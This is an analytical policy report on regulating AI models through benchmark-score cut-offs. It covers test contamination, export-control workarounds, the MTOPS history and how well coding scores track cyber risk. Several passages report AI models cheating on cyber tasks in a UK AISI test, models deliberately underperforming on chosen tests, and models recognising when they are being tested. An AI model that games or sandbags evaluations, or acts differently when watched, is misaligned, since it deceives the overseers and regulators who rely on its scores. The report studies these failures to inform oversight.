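A model that reproduces little of a benchmark may still have been trained on its problems. ERNIE reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+, which extends the same problems as HumanEval with more tests. This is probably because HumanEval+ has different reference solutions, so a model that had memorised the original ones would not match them. A model trained on reworded problems might not reproduce any of the originals either.

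The researchers also recalculated each score with every leaked problem marked wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%. The second figure is a lower bound, since a model that has memorised a problem may also be able to solve it. ERNIE's real ability could lie almost anywhere between the two figures, so its score is little help in deciding which side of a 67% cut-off it belongs on.

Newer tests, in which models work on whole software projects, have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a benchmark of 500 real problems from public software projects. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

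Models can also inflate their scores without the developer's help. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated on cyber tasks in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### A harmless model above the cut-off

Suppose a small company trains a 7-billion-parameter model on public data that contains reworded HumanEval problems. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, such training raised a model's score from 32.9% to 67.7%. The example rule would restrict the company's model, even though it had mainly learned to solve HumanEval's 164 short exercises and would be no more useful to a criminal than an unrestricted model that scored 33%.

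Unlike the wish for good publicity, a ceiling rule gives developers a reason to remove test problems from their training data. But they have to find the copies first, and a company that builds on someone else's base model may never see the data it was trained on. A fairer rule would let a developer contest a high score by having the model take a new test of similar difficulty.

### Scores that are too low

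Experiments have shown that developers can make models underperform on chosen tests. Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on one coding task, noted that hidden tests would check the result.

Both findings make a low score even weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. Yet a ceiling rule relies on low scores to decide which models developers can release freely.

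The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that AI companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold (an average of 1.44 on a scale from −2 to 2) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They agreed less strongly (1.20) that thresholds suffer from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The survey recorded opinions about what companies would do and did not observe their behaviour.

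### Nvidia's chips for China

The best evidence that companies design products to stay below a legal limit comes from computer chips. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to SemiAnalysis, the rule applied only to chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also reached 4,800 on a measure of computing power. That measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second and a computing score of 4,992 (312 trillion operations per second × 16 bits).

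Nvidia had a strong reason to find a way around the rule. Fortune (2023) reports that the company had expected $400 million in quarterly sales from China. Data Center Dynamics reported that in November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia began selling the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800. According to Reuters, the H800 had about half the H100's data transfer rate, but Nvidia did not disclose the exact differences.

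The export controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one, and it chose the one that mattered less to its customers. SemiAnalysis judged that the new chips performed almost identically to the old ones in practice and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. According to CSET, the US agency in charge of export controls believed that the new chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET also notes that Nvidia had acted legally.

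The agency rewrote the rule in October 2023, dropping the limit on data transfer rate and adding one on performance density. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as a response to workarounds. Nvidia's regulatory filing, reprinted in Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA’s China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs*, lists the A800 and H800 among the chips the new rule covered. The original limits had lasted a year, and the new ones did not affect the chips already in China.

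Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) notes that Intel, like Nvidia, released a cut-down AI processor within months of the first rule.

A ceiling on test scores would encourage the same response. If the test measured an ability that most customers don't need, a developer could sell a model that was weak in that ability and strong in everything else. This would serve the regulator's purpose if the weak ability was the dangerous one. If the test was HumanEval, the model would be bad at short Python exercises but could still have dangerous abilities.

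A model's low benchmark score may not reflect what it can do, and users may be able to raise the score with further training or better software. In this respect, models are harder to regulate than chips such as Nvidia's A800, whose slower data exchange any owner could measure.

### Unpublished test problems

Testers can guard against contamination by keeping the problems secret or using new ones each time. Yang and colleagues recommend new, one-time exams, such as those from weekly programming competitions. LiveCodeBench already does something similar. According to *TRACER*, it keeps collecting new problems and sorts them by release date, so testers can pick ones published after a model's training.

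Models can score much lower when they are retested on altered problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment using 89 software tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. A cut-off of 67% would restrict both models based on the original tasks but only Kimi based on the altered ones, so a regulator cannot apply the same cut-off to new problems without checking their difficulty.

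OpenAI describes having experts write new problems privately as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. The problems may also not stay secret for long, because testing a model that runs on the developer's own servers normally means sending the problems there, where the developer could keep them. Training on such data can raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A regulator should therefore either use each set of problems only once or run the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor.

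Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including many tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which showed less contamination, but later audited that benchmark too, with five software engineers reviewing each suspect task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

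These benchmarks were widely used, and specialists had already screened the first one for faulty problems. A secret test written by a small team could easily contain as many mistakes, and far fewer people could notice them. Under a ceiling rule, tests that reject correct solutions would lower scores and let some capable models through.

The secrecy can also extend from the problems to the rules around them, as it has with the US government's classified benchmark. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested records on the government's review framework and sued to get them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the group received 132 pages with almost everything of substance blacked out. Its lead lawyer argued that secrecy invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*,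 points out that the companies that have read the framework are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out. The companies with the most to gain from gaming the rules may therefore know them best.

A regulator could avoid some of these drawbacks by publishing each set of problems after its last use. Outsiders could then check old results, and the published problems would no longer help a developer prepare for the next test.

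### Tests by an outside body

An outside tester has less reason than the developer to want a particular score. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues preferred accredited third parties (an average of 1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or AI companies (0.79) for checking whether a model exceeds a threshold.

But an independent tester is of limited use without access to the training data or the base model. Yang and colleagues compared methods for finding contamination, most of which need the training data, and called detection without it an open problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* made more progress without the data, but only because the companies had published their base models. The developer of a closed model would have to provide this access and let the tester confirm that the version under test is the one customers will get, which Chatbot Arena did not guarantee.

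Outside testers can sometimes assess a model quickly, but checking for gaming may take longer. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint British and American government study of a Chinese model. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Eleven days may be enough for a preliminary assessment, but they leave little time to look for contamination or try hard to bring out hidden abilities.

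The main drawbacks are the time and money required and the risk that a developer's secrets leak. The research centers that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors already have staff and secure buildings, but a regulator that had to create such a center would need more time and money.

### Checks after release

A regulator can buy access to a released model like any other customer, run the test again and compare the result with the reported score. This would catch a developer that submitted one version and sold another. If both scores are averages of 20 runs on the same 164 problems, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points, so a gap between a reported score of 64% and a retest score of 70% needs an explanation.

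Schuett and colleagues found support for such checks, although their experts preferred testing before release (1.46) to testing after it (1.04). The experts also favoured testing at regular intervals (1.41) and with each new version (1.30). Repeated tests cost more, but testers can use them to try new ways of bringing out a model's abilities.

A second test doesn't help if the model underperforms on that one too. The regulator would also need to look at what people do with the model, for example by collecting reports from users and security companies. A check after release comes too late for an open-weight model.

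### Penalties for misreporting

Fines would make false reports riskier, but a regulator would have to prove that a report was false. Honest testers can get very different scores for the same model, so a developer can blame a low score on its choice of prompt or on bad luck. A fixed testing procedure removes most of these excuses. The regulator could also require developers to keep a record of every run, so that they cannot report only the lowest score. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and ban companies from withdrawing any.

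A developer required to report every result can avoid reporting bad ones by running fewer tests. Penalties would therefore have to cover failure to test as well as false reports.

Penalties would not have stopped Nvidia, however, which broke no rule because the chips it sold really were below the limit. Penalties can deter a developer from lying about a score, but if a model genuinely scores 66% and is still dangerous, the regulator can only change the test or the cut-off.

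## How quickly does a fixed score go out of date?

A regulator would soon have to reconsider a cut-off score even if every developer tested honestly. The best models improve quickly, and small open-weight models often reach the same scores within a year. Legislators might choose a score that only one company's model can reach, but many models may reach it by the time the law takes effect.

### HumanEval from 2021 to 2024

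The table compares GPT-4, whose published score is the example rule's cut-off, with earlier and later models. Chen and colleagues measured the two scores from 2021, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* lists scores for code-davinci-002, Code Llama and Phind-CodeLlama. Developers published the remaining scores for their own models.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Weights | HumanEval pass@1 |
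|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | GPT-J | 6 billion | Open | 11.4% |
| July 2021 | Codex | 12 billion | Closed | 28.8% |
| 2022 | code-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Not published | Closed | 47.0% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Not published | Closed | 67.0% |
| August 2023 | Code Llama Python (Meta) | 7 billion | Open | 38.4% |
| August 2023 | Phind-CodeLlama Python | 34 billion | Open | 69.5% |
| November 2023 | DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | Open | 78.6% |
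| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Not published | Closed | 92.0% |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder (Alibaba) | 7 billion | Open | 88.4% |

For about five months, the example rule would have covered only leading models. In August 2023 Phind, a start-up with a search engine for programmers, fine-tuned one of Meta's models. The fine-tuned model, which anyone could download, beat GPT-4's published score.

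Models that run on a laptop followed within eight months of GPT-4's release. When compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, DeepSeek-Coder needs about 3.4 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. Legislators would have struggled to act in that time. California's SB 1047 took more than seven months to go from introduction to the governor's veto. A bill introduced on the day of GPT-4's release and passed at the same speed would have become law at about the time DeepSeek published its model.

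These small models were not as good as GPT-4. Later versions of GPT-4 scored between 80% and 88% when other testers ran them, and contamination probably explains some of the rise in small models' scores. But the example rule depends only on the score, so it would have restricted all of the small models.

Developers also needed fewer parameters for the same result. By late 2023 a fine-tuned model from the software company Replit scored 30.5% with 2.7 billion parameters, slightly more than Codex had scored with 12 billion two years earlier. Other tests show a similar lag between the leaders and small models. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in 2025 that the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. The comparison used several measures, including MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

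Whether this makes the 67% cut-off out of date depends on its purpose. If legislators wanted to cover only the most advanced models, the cut-off failed after five months. If they thought that a model at that level was dangerous in anyone's hands, then DeepSeek-Coder was as dangerous as GPT-4, and the cut-off would still be correct but much harder to enforce. The events in the table also happened without an access limit. Phind could not have published its model in a country that applied the example rule, although developers elsewhere could have published theirs.

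By mid-2024 the benchmark was close to saturation, which is when leading models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. A model that scores 92% fails only 13 of the 164 problems, and as an estimate of its wider ability that score has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. A regulator could have kept up with the leading models by raising the cut-off from 67% to perhaps 90%, but after that would have needed a different test.

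### Harder tests

Test designers have responded with much harder questions. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, on which the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though that model could use tools, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, if a law had set a cut-off of 67% in January 2025, a model would have passed it in less than two years. The exam's makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, so a law that named the original would already refer to an old version.

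OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, eighteen months after introducing it. The company had built the benchmark by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, August 2024). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress.

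Its audit of 138 often-failed tasks, described earlier, found that 59.4% were flawed. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description did not mention. Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for requirements that were not in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

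About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The leading models were therefore close to the highest score that skill alone could be expected to produce. Some raised their scores further by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which contained a detail missing from the task. A legal cut-off of 85% on this benchmark would mostly have measured how much of the test a model had seen in training.

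Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In February 2026, it also made major changes to the software that runs models on the benchmark, so scores from before and after that date are hard to compare. A regulator who improved an official test would face the same problem and would have to retest older models to see which side of the cut-off they now fell on.

Coding tests may age faster than most. Epoch AI found that AI progress has accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning to improve their models in them. Automatic checking makes a test like HumanEval attractive to a regulator, because it is cheap and leaves little room to dispute a grade, but it also helps developers train models past the cut-off.

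### The falling cost of a given score

The cost of reaching a score matters too, because a model that needs $1,000 of computation to solve a problem is little use to most criminals. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score over time on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

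*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by an average of about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year. The fall was much steeper for a score of 75% on the GPQA Diamond science test. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

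The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by a factor of about 75 a year at first and 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A high price therefore limits access for only a short time. At the average rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year, $6 in two years and less than 50 cents in three. A regulator who left a model alone because it was too expensive to misuse would have to reassess it within a year or so.

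The exact rate of decline in prices is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and others of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. None of Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks covers programming, but mathematics, the nearest subject, had the fastest decline, at 16-fold to 19-fold a year. They measured prices, and a reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' subsidies may explain part of the fall. Any subsidy could end, which matters for forecasts, but a low price helps someone who wants to misuse a model whatever the reason for it.

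### Time horizons

A scale without a maximum can avoid saturation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

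At this rate, a cut-off set at twice the horizon of today's best model would last less than four months, and one set at ten times that horizon would last a year. Legislators who wanted a cut-off to outlast the legislative process would have to set it far above any level they could test.

According to the METR article, AI models are getting harder to measure. METR has skilled people attempt each task to find out how long it takes. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. As models' horizons grow, testers need longer tasks, which cost more to time. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would mean paying for 3,200 hours of specialist work, and the best models might double their horizon before the people finished.

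The growth rate of METR's time horizons is also more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

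An error of 2.3-fold matters little to a forecaster, because it is about 1.2 doublings and shifts the estimated date at which models reach a given level by little more than four months. It is a bigger problem for a regulator, who has to decide about a particular model on a particular day. If the cut-off were 20 hours, a model measured at 27 hours might have a true horizon of 12 hours.

Equal multiples of a time horizon do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty is more regular above 30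 minutes, the range that a current cut-off would use.

### US limits on exports of fast computers

The US government repeatedly updated a similar limit on computer exports during the 1990s. It required a licence to export computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to countries such as China, India and Russia, because fast computers had military as well as civilian uses. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, counts seven revisions since 1993. Together they raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, from about 195 MTOPS to 190,000.

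The US limit on the performance of computers exported to countries like Russia and China was 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in August 2000, according to GAO. President Clinton raised it to 85,000 in January 2001, as the Department of Commerce's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* records, and President Bush raised it to 190,000 a year later. The government argued that computers at the earlier levels had become so widely available that it could no longer control them.

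Officials had never settled what the limit on computer exports was for. GAO complained in 2000 that the government had not clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance, or how countries of concern could benefit from the computers. Without that, nobody could say whether a higher limit was safe. A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase by examining foreign supply, every significant military use and the effect on national security. GAO found that the increases in January 2001 and in 2002 were both inadequately justified. Defense Department officials said that the figure of 190,000 was based on the market and what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses.

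The government also relied on companies for its facts. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, asked for the 2002 increase. Its members told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and the president's report named ten companies as suppliers. When GAO contacted them, only Unisys was making such a server. Commerce had not checked the claim with a formal study of foreign supply, saying it lacked the resources. Waiting would have done little harm, since in 2001 exporters had applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above the old limit, and Commerce approved all but one.

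The 1996 revision set different limits for military and civilian users, so exporters had to decide for themselves whether a sale needed a licence. According to GAO, this was particularly difficult in China, where the two kinds of user are hard to tell apart. The government dropped the distinction in 2000. It also struggled to check how buyers used the computers it had approved, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks in China were overdue.

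Meanwhile, the measure itself had gone out of date. Officials and industry agreed that MTOPS no longer reflected a computer's real performance, and GAO had recommended new measures in 2000. But the secretary of commerce pointed out that Congress had written MTOPS into law, so the president could change the threshold without being able to change the unit. The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS only in 2006, with a measure called adjusted peak performance.

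Buyers could also link many smaller computers together. The State Department thought such clusters had made the limits ineffective. The Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a single fast machine, and GAO pointed out that clusters were hard to operate without a manufacturer's software. By the middle of the decade, clusters made up most of the world's 500 fastest computers, which supported the State Department's view. A similar problem arises for an AI rule when cheap software or repeated attempts let a weaker model match a stronger one.

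### Scheduled revision

The simplest remedy is to review the cut-off at fixed intervals. California's SB 53 already requires yearly recommendations on its definitions. A schedule gives developers some warning of changes and prevents a rule from staying in force only through neglect.

AI progress may be too fast for a yearly review. Each of the seven revisions of the computer limit raised it by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Time horizons grow that much in five months. To keep the steps the same size, a regulator would have to revise the cut-off more than twice a year and justify each change. If the regulator lacked staff, it would probably rely on the companies for evidence, as Commerce did.

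A schedule for revising the cut-off is more useful if the regulator can also replace the test, as the EU's AI Act allows. A law that named HumanEval would repeat the mistake Congress made with MTOPS, because the regulator could change only the cut-off, even after every leading model scored close to the maximum.

### Expiry dates

Legislators could instead have the rule expire on a set date unless they renew it. Those who want to keep the limit would then have to justify it. This suits a rule like the example, which within eight months covered open-weight models running on laptops and was unlikely to control them after that.

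An expiry date can end a rule while the danger it addresses remains. Legislators may fail to renew a useful rule because of an unrelated dispute, or renew a useless one without examining it. The law behind the export limits on computers, the Export Administration Act of 1979, also had an expiry date. It lapsed in 1994, and Congress revived it only briefly, in 2000 and 2001. Presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force, so the expiry date mainly moved the decision from Congress to the president.

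An expired limit is harder to reinstate effectively for open-weight models, because a developer could wait for the expiry date and publish a model's weights the next day. An expiry date is safer for limits on hosted products.

### Cut-offs relative to the best model

A relative cut-off, like the one Bleys proposed in 2023, moves without any decision by the regulator. A cut-off set at 90% of the best HumanEval score would have risen from 60.3% in March 2023, when GPT-4 led with 67.0%, to 82.8% in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.0%.

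A cut-off set relative to the best score would have released GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder from the limit. It would also have restricted Qwen2.5-Coder, which fits on a laptop but scored 88.4%. Scores bunch together near the top of a saturated test, and this cut-off can never rise above 90%, so even a relative rule ends up covering small models. A relative rule works better on a scale with no maximum. If the cut-off were half the longest time horizon, a leading model would leave the restricted group once a rival's horizon was twice as long, which would take about 3.6 months at the current rate.

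On such a scale, a relative rule mainly gives defenders a head start of a few months. If that is the aim, a fixed waiting period would be easier to administer and would not make one company's launch date depend on a competitor's progress. The regulator would also not have to decide whether models used only inside companies count when it identifies the best one.

The main objection is that the limit can rise even when the danger hasn't fallen, as happened with the computer limits. In 2001 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. The limit was already 85,000 by then, and the government more than doubled it in January 2002. Progress in the computer market had not made a 10,000-MTOPS machine any less useful for designing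 a warhead.

The government's approach is partly defensible, because an American export licence does little to stop a country from getting a computer it can buy elsewhere. The same is true of restricting an AI model when an equally good one is free to download. But this only justifies dropping a limit that no longer works. It doesn't show that the danger has passed, and a rule that raises the limit automatically hides the difference between an ineffective limit and an unnecessary one. GAO complained that the government had never looked into whether the computers covered by the 2002 increase were available elsewhere.

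### Cut-offs tied to a fixed harm

The remaining option is to derive the cut-off from a fixed harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. A regulator might restrict any model that lets an amateur carry out an attack that now takes an expert team. The cut-off would stay the same when a better model came out. SB 1047's original clause also fixed a level of ability, but did not tie it to any harm.

A limit of this kind still needs updating, because the harm depends on more than the model. Once hospitals and banks have fixed the flaws a model can find, the same ability does less damage and the regulator can relax the limit. But a model that was harmless when tested may become dangerous once someone builds better software around it, so the regulator would have to retest old models as well as new ones. Updating the limit this way is more work than calculating 90% of the best score, and estimates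 of AI risk are still too rough to support an exact number.

A fixed limit would also cover more models every year, because developers keep reaching the same ability with smaller models and at lower cost. Covering them all may be right for a danger as serious as a biological weapon, but the rule would eventually apply to thousands of small developers and to models that people can store on a laptop. Once it does, the regulator could do more good by protecting likely targets than by deciding who may use a model.

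## Does a coding score show how dangerous a model is, and do other tests do better?

A rule can use a score that is accurate, up to date and not gamed, and still restrict the wrong models if the test lacks validity, meaning its scores don't track what people use them to judge. HumanEval scores tend to rise with a model's general ability, but models with the same score can differ widely in how well they do longer and more dangerous work. Tests of hacking are more relevant to a rule about hacking, but they cost more, and the best models soon become too capable for them to measure.

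### From a short function to a cyberattack

Coding ability matters to regulators mainly because it might help with cyberattacks or speed up AI research. HumanEval tests for these uses only very indirectly, by asking a model to write short functions from exact descriptions. To attack a company, a model has to understand large programs that other people wrote, find a flaw that nobody has described, turn it into a working attack, and combine several such attacks to move through a network that someone may be defending.

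A model that finds a flaw may still be unable to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the example of a program that lets outsiders corrupt a computer's memory. Working out the precise input that makes the program run an attacker's code is a separate task from spotting the faulty lines. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but it was unsure how much better the model was at finding them. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

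Exploiting a single flaw is also much easier than carrying out a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which test one skill at a time, but completed a simulated 32-step attack in only 3 of 10 attempts.

A HumanEval score is also only weakly linked to a model's ability to do AI research, because the test doesn't involve deciding which experiments are worth running, training models or interpreting the results.

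### The case for coding as a proxy

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings that about 15 benchmarks give the same models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A coding score is therefore some evidence of ability in other subjects.

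Models have also improved at similar rates in hacking and general software work. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. METR's results for software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over roughly the same period.

This evidence supports using coding scores to track the progress of AI as a whole, but it gives weaker support for decisions about individual models. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, two tests with a rank correlation of 0.68 will put about one pair of models in four in opposite orders. The correlation may also overstate how well the tests agree on models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones a regulator will more often have to compare. Epoch AI points out that models released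 years apart rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlation.

The correlation could also weaken once a rule depends on it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why scores rise together. A single underlying ability might improve performance at everything, or developers might work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, developers could more easily build a model that is weak only in the tested ability.

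Some evidence supports the second explanation. One dimension accounts for about half the variation in Epoch AI's benchmark data, but a smaller one separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their overall results predict. Such differences are weak evidence, according to the earlier analysis, because a developer's special effort in one subject could still help with others.

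### Equal scores, different abilities

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collects the results of 33 models on four benchmarks. Three models had the same HumanEval score but very different scores on GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) and the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics). The last column combines each model's scores on all four benchmarks.

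| Model | HumanEval | GPQA-diamond | MATH, level 5 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.3% | 53.5% | 61.4% | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.3% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.3% | 36.4% | 33.6% | −0.17 |

The example rule would restrict all three models, although the smallest solved just over half as many of the hard mathematics problems as the other two.

A model's results can also differ from one hacking test to another. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but in the 32-step attack it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest closed models. If short hacking tasks are an unreliable guide to performance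 in long attacks, short Python exercises are likely to be even less reliable. The institute treats the long-attack comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such attacks and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

A model can also lead in hacking without leading in coding. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came third on an index of coding agents but was well ahead of other models in offensive security, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. A cut-off set to catch only the best coding model would have missed the model.

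### The Joint Research Centre's combined score

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose to replace single benchmarks with a weighted sum of several. Their suggested basket has six: HumanEval, GPQA-diamond, MATH level 5, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and a light version of MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. The calculation has five steps:

1. The regulator tests a wide range of models on every benchmark and puts the scores in a table.
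2. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average score and divides by a measure of how far the scores spread, so that tests with different scales count equally.
3. It applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models.
4. It uses these weights to calculate a combined score for each model.
5. It chooses a reference model that it considers borderline, and uses that model's combined score as the cut-off.

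The worked example uses only the first four benchmarks. With each result written as a fraction, the formula is

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four tests. Its combined score, which becomes the cut-off, is 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o only as an illustration and considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic choices by July 2025.

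Nine of the 33 models reach this cut-off, compared with 25 that score at least 67% on HumanEval. The combined score is also harder to inflate by accident. If Qwen2.5 7B had memorised all of HumanEval and scored 100%, its combined score would have risen only from −0.17 to 0.18. A model close to the cut-off can cross it more easily, and Qwen2.5 72B could fall below it by scoring 6 points lower on HumanEval.

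Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking's stability by changing the data and comparing the new order with the old one using Kendall's tau, another measure that is 1 for identical rankings. Removing HumanEval gave a tau of 0.93, which means that 18 of the 528 pairs of models changed places. Adding random errors of about 5 points to every result gave 0.91, or 23 pairs. Among the tests that removed two benchmarks, dropping HumanEval and MMLU-Pro changed the ranking most, giving 0.80, or 53 pairs.

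The ranking as a whole is therefore fairly stable, but an access rule depends on the few models near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have ranked above GPT-4o with less than 2 more points on GPQA-diamond. A stable ranking can also be wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, at 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview, which is almost certainly an error. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept with many known failures.

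To save money, they would test models in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and only models that also did well in science and mathematics would have to take the more expensive ones. Developers could calculate their own scores from a published formula, so the rule would be predictable in the short run. But the regulator would update the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months, and it might soon drop HumanEval, because the study's standard excludes a benchmark once the top three models are within a point of its ceiling.

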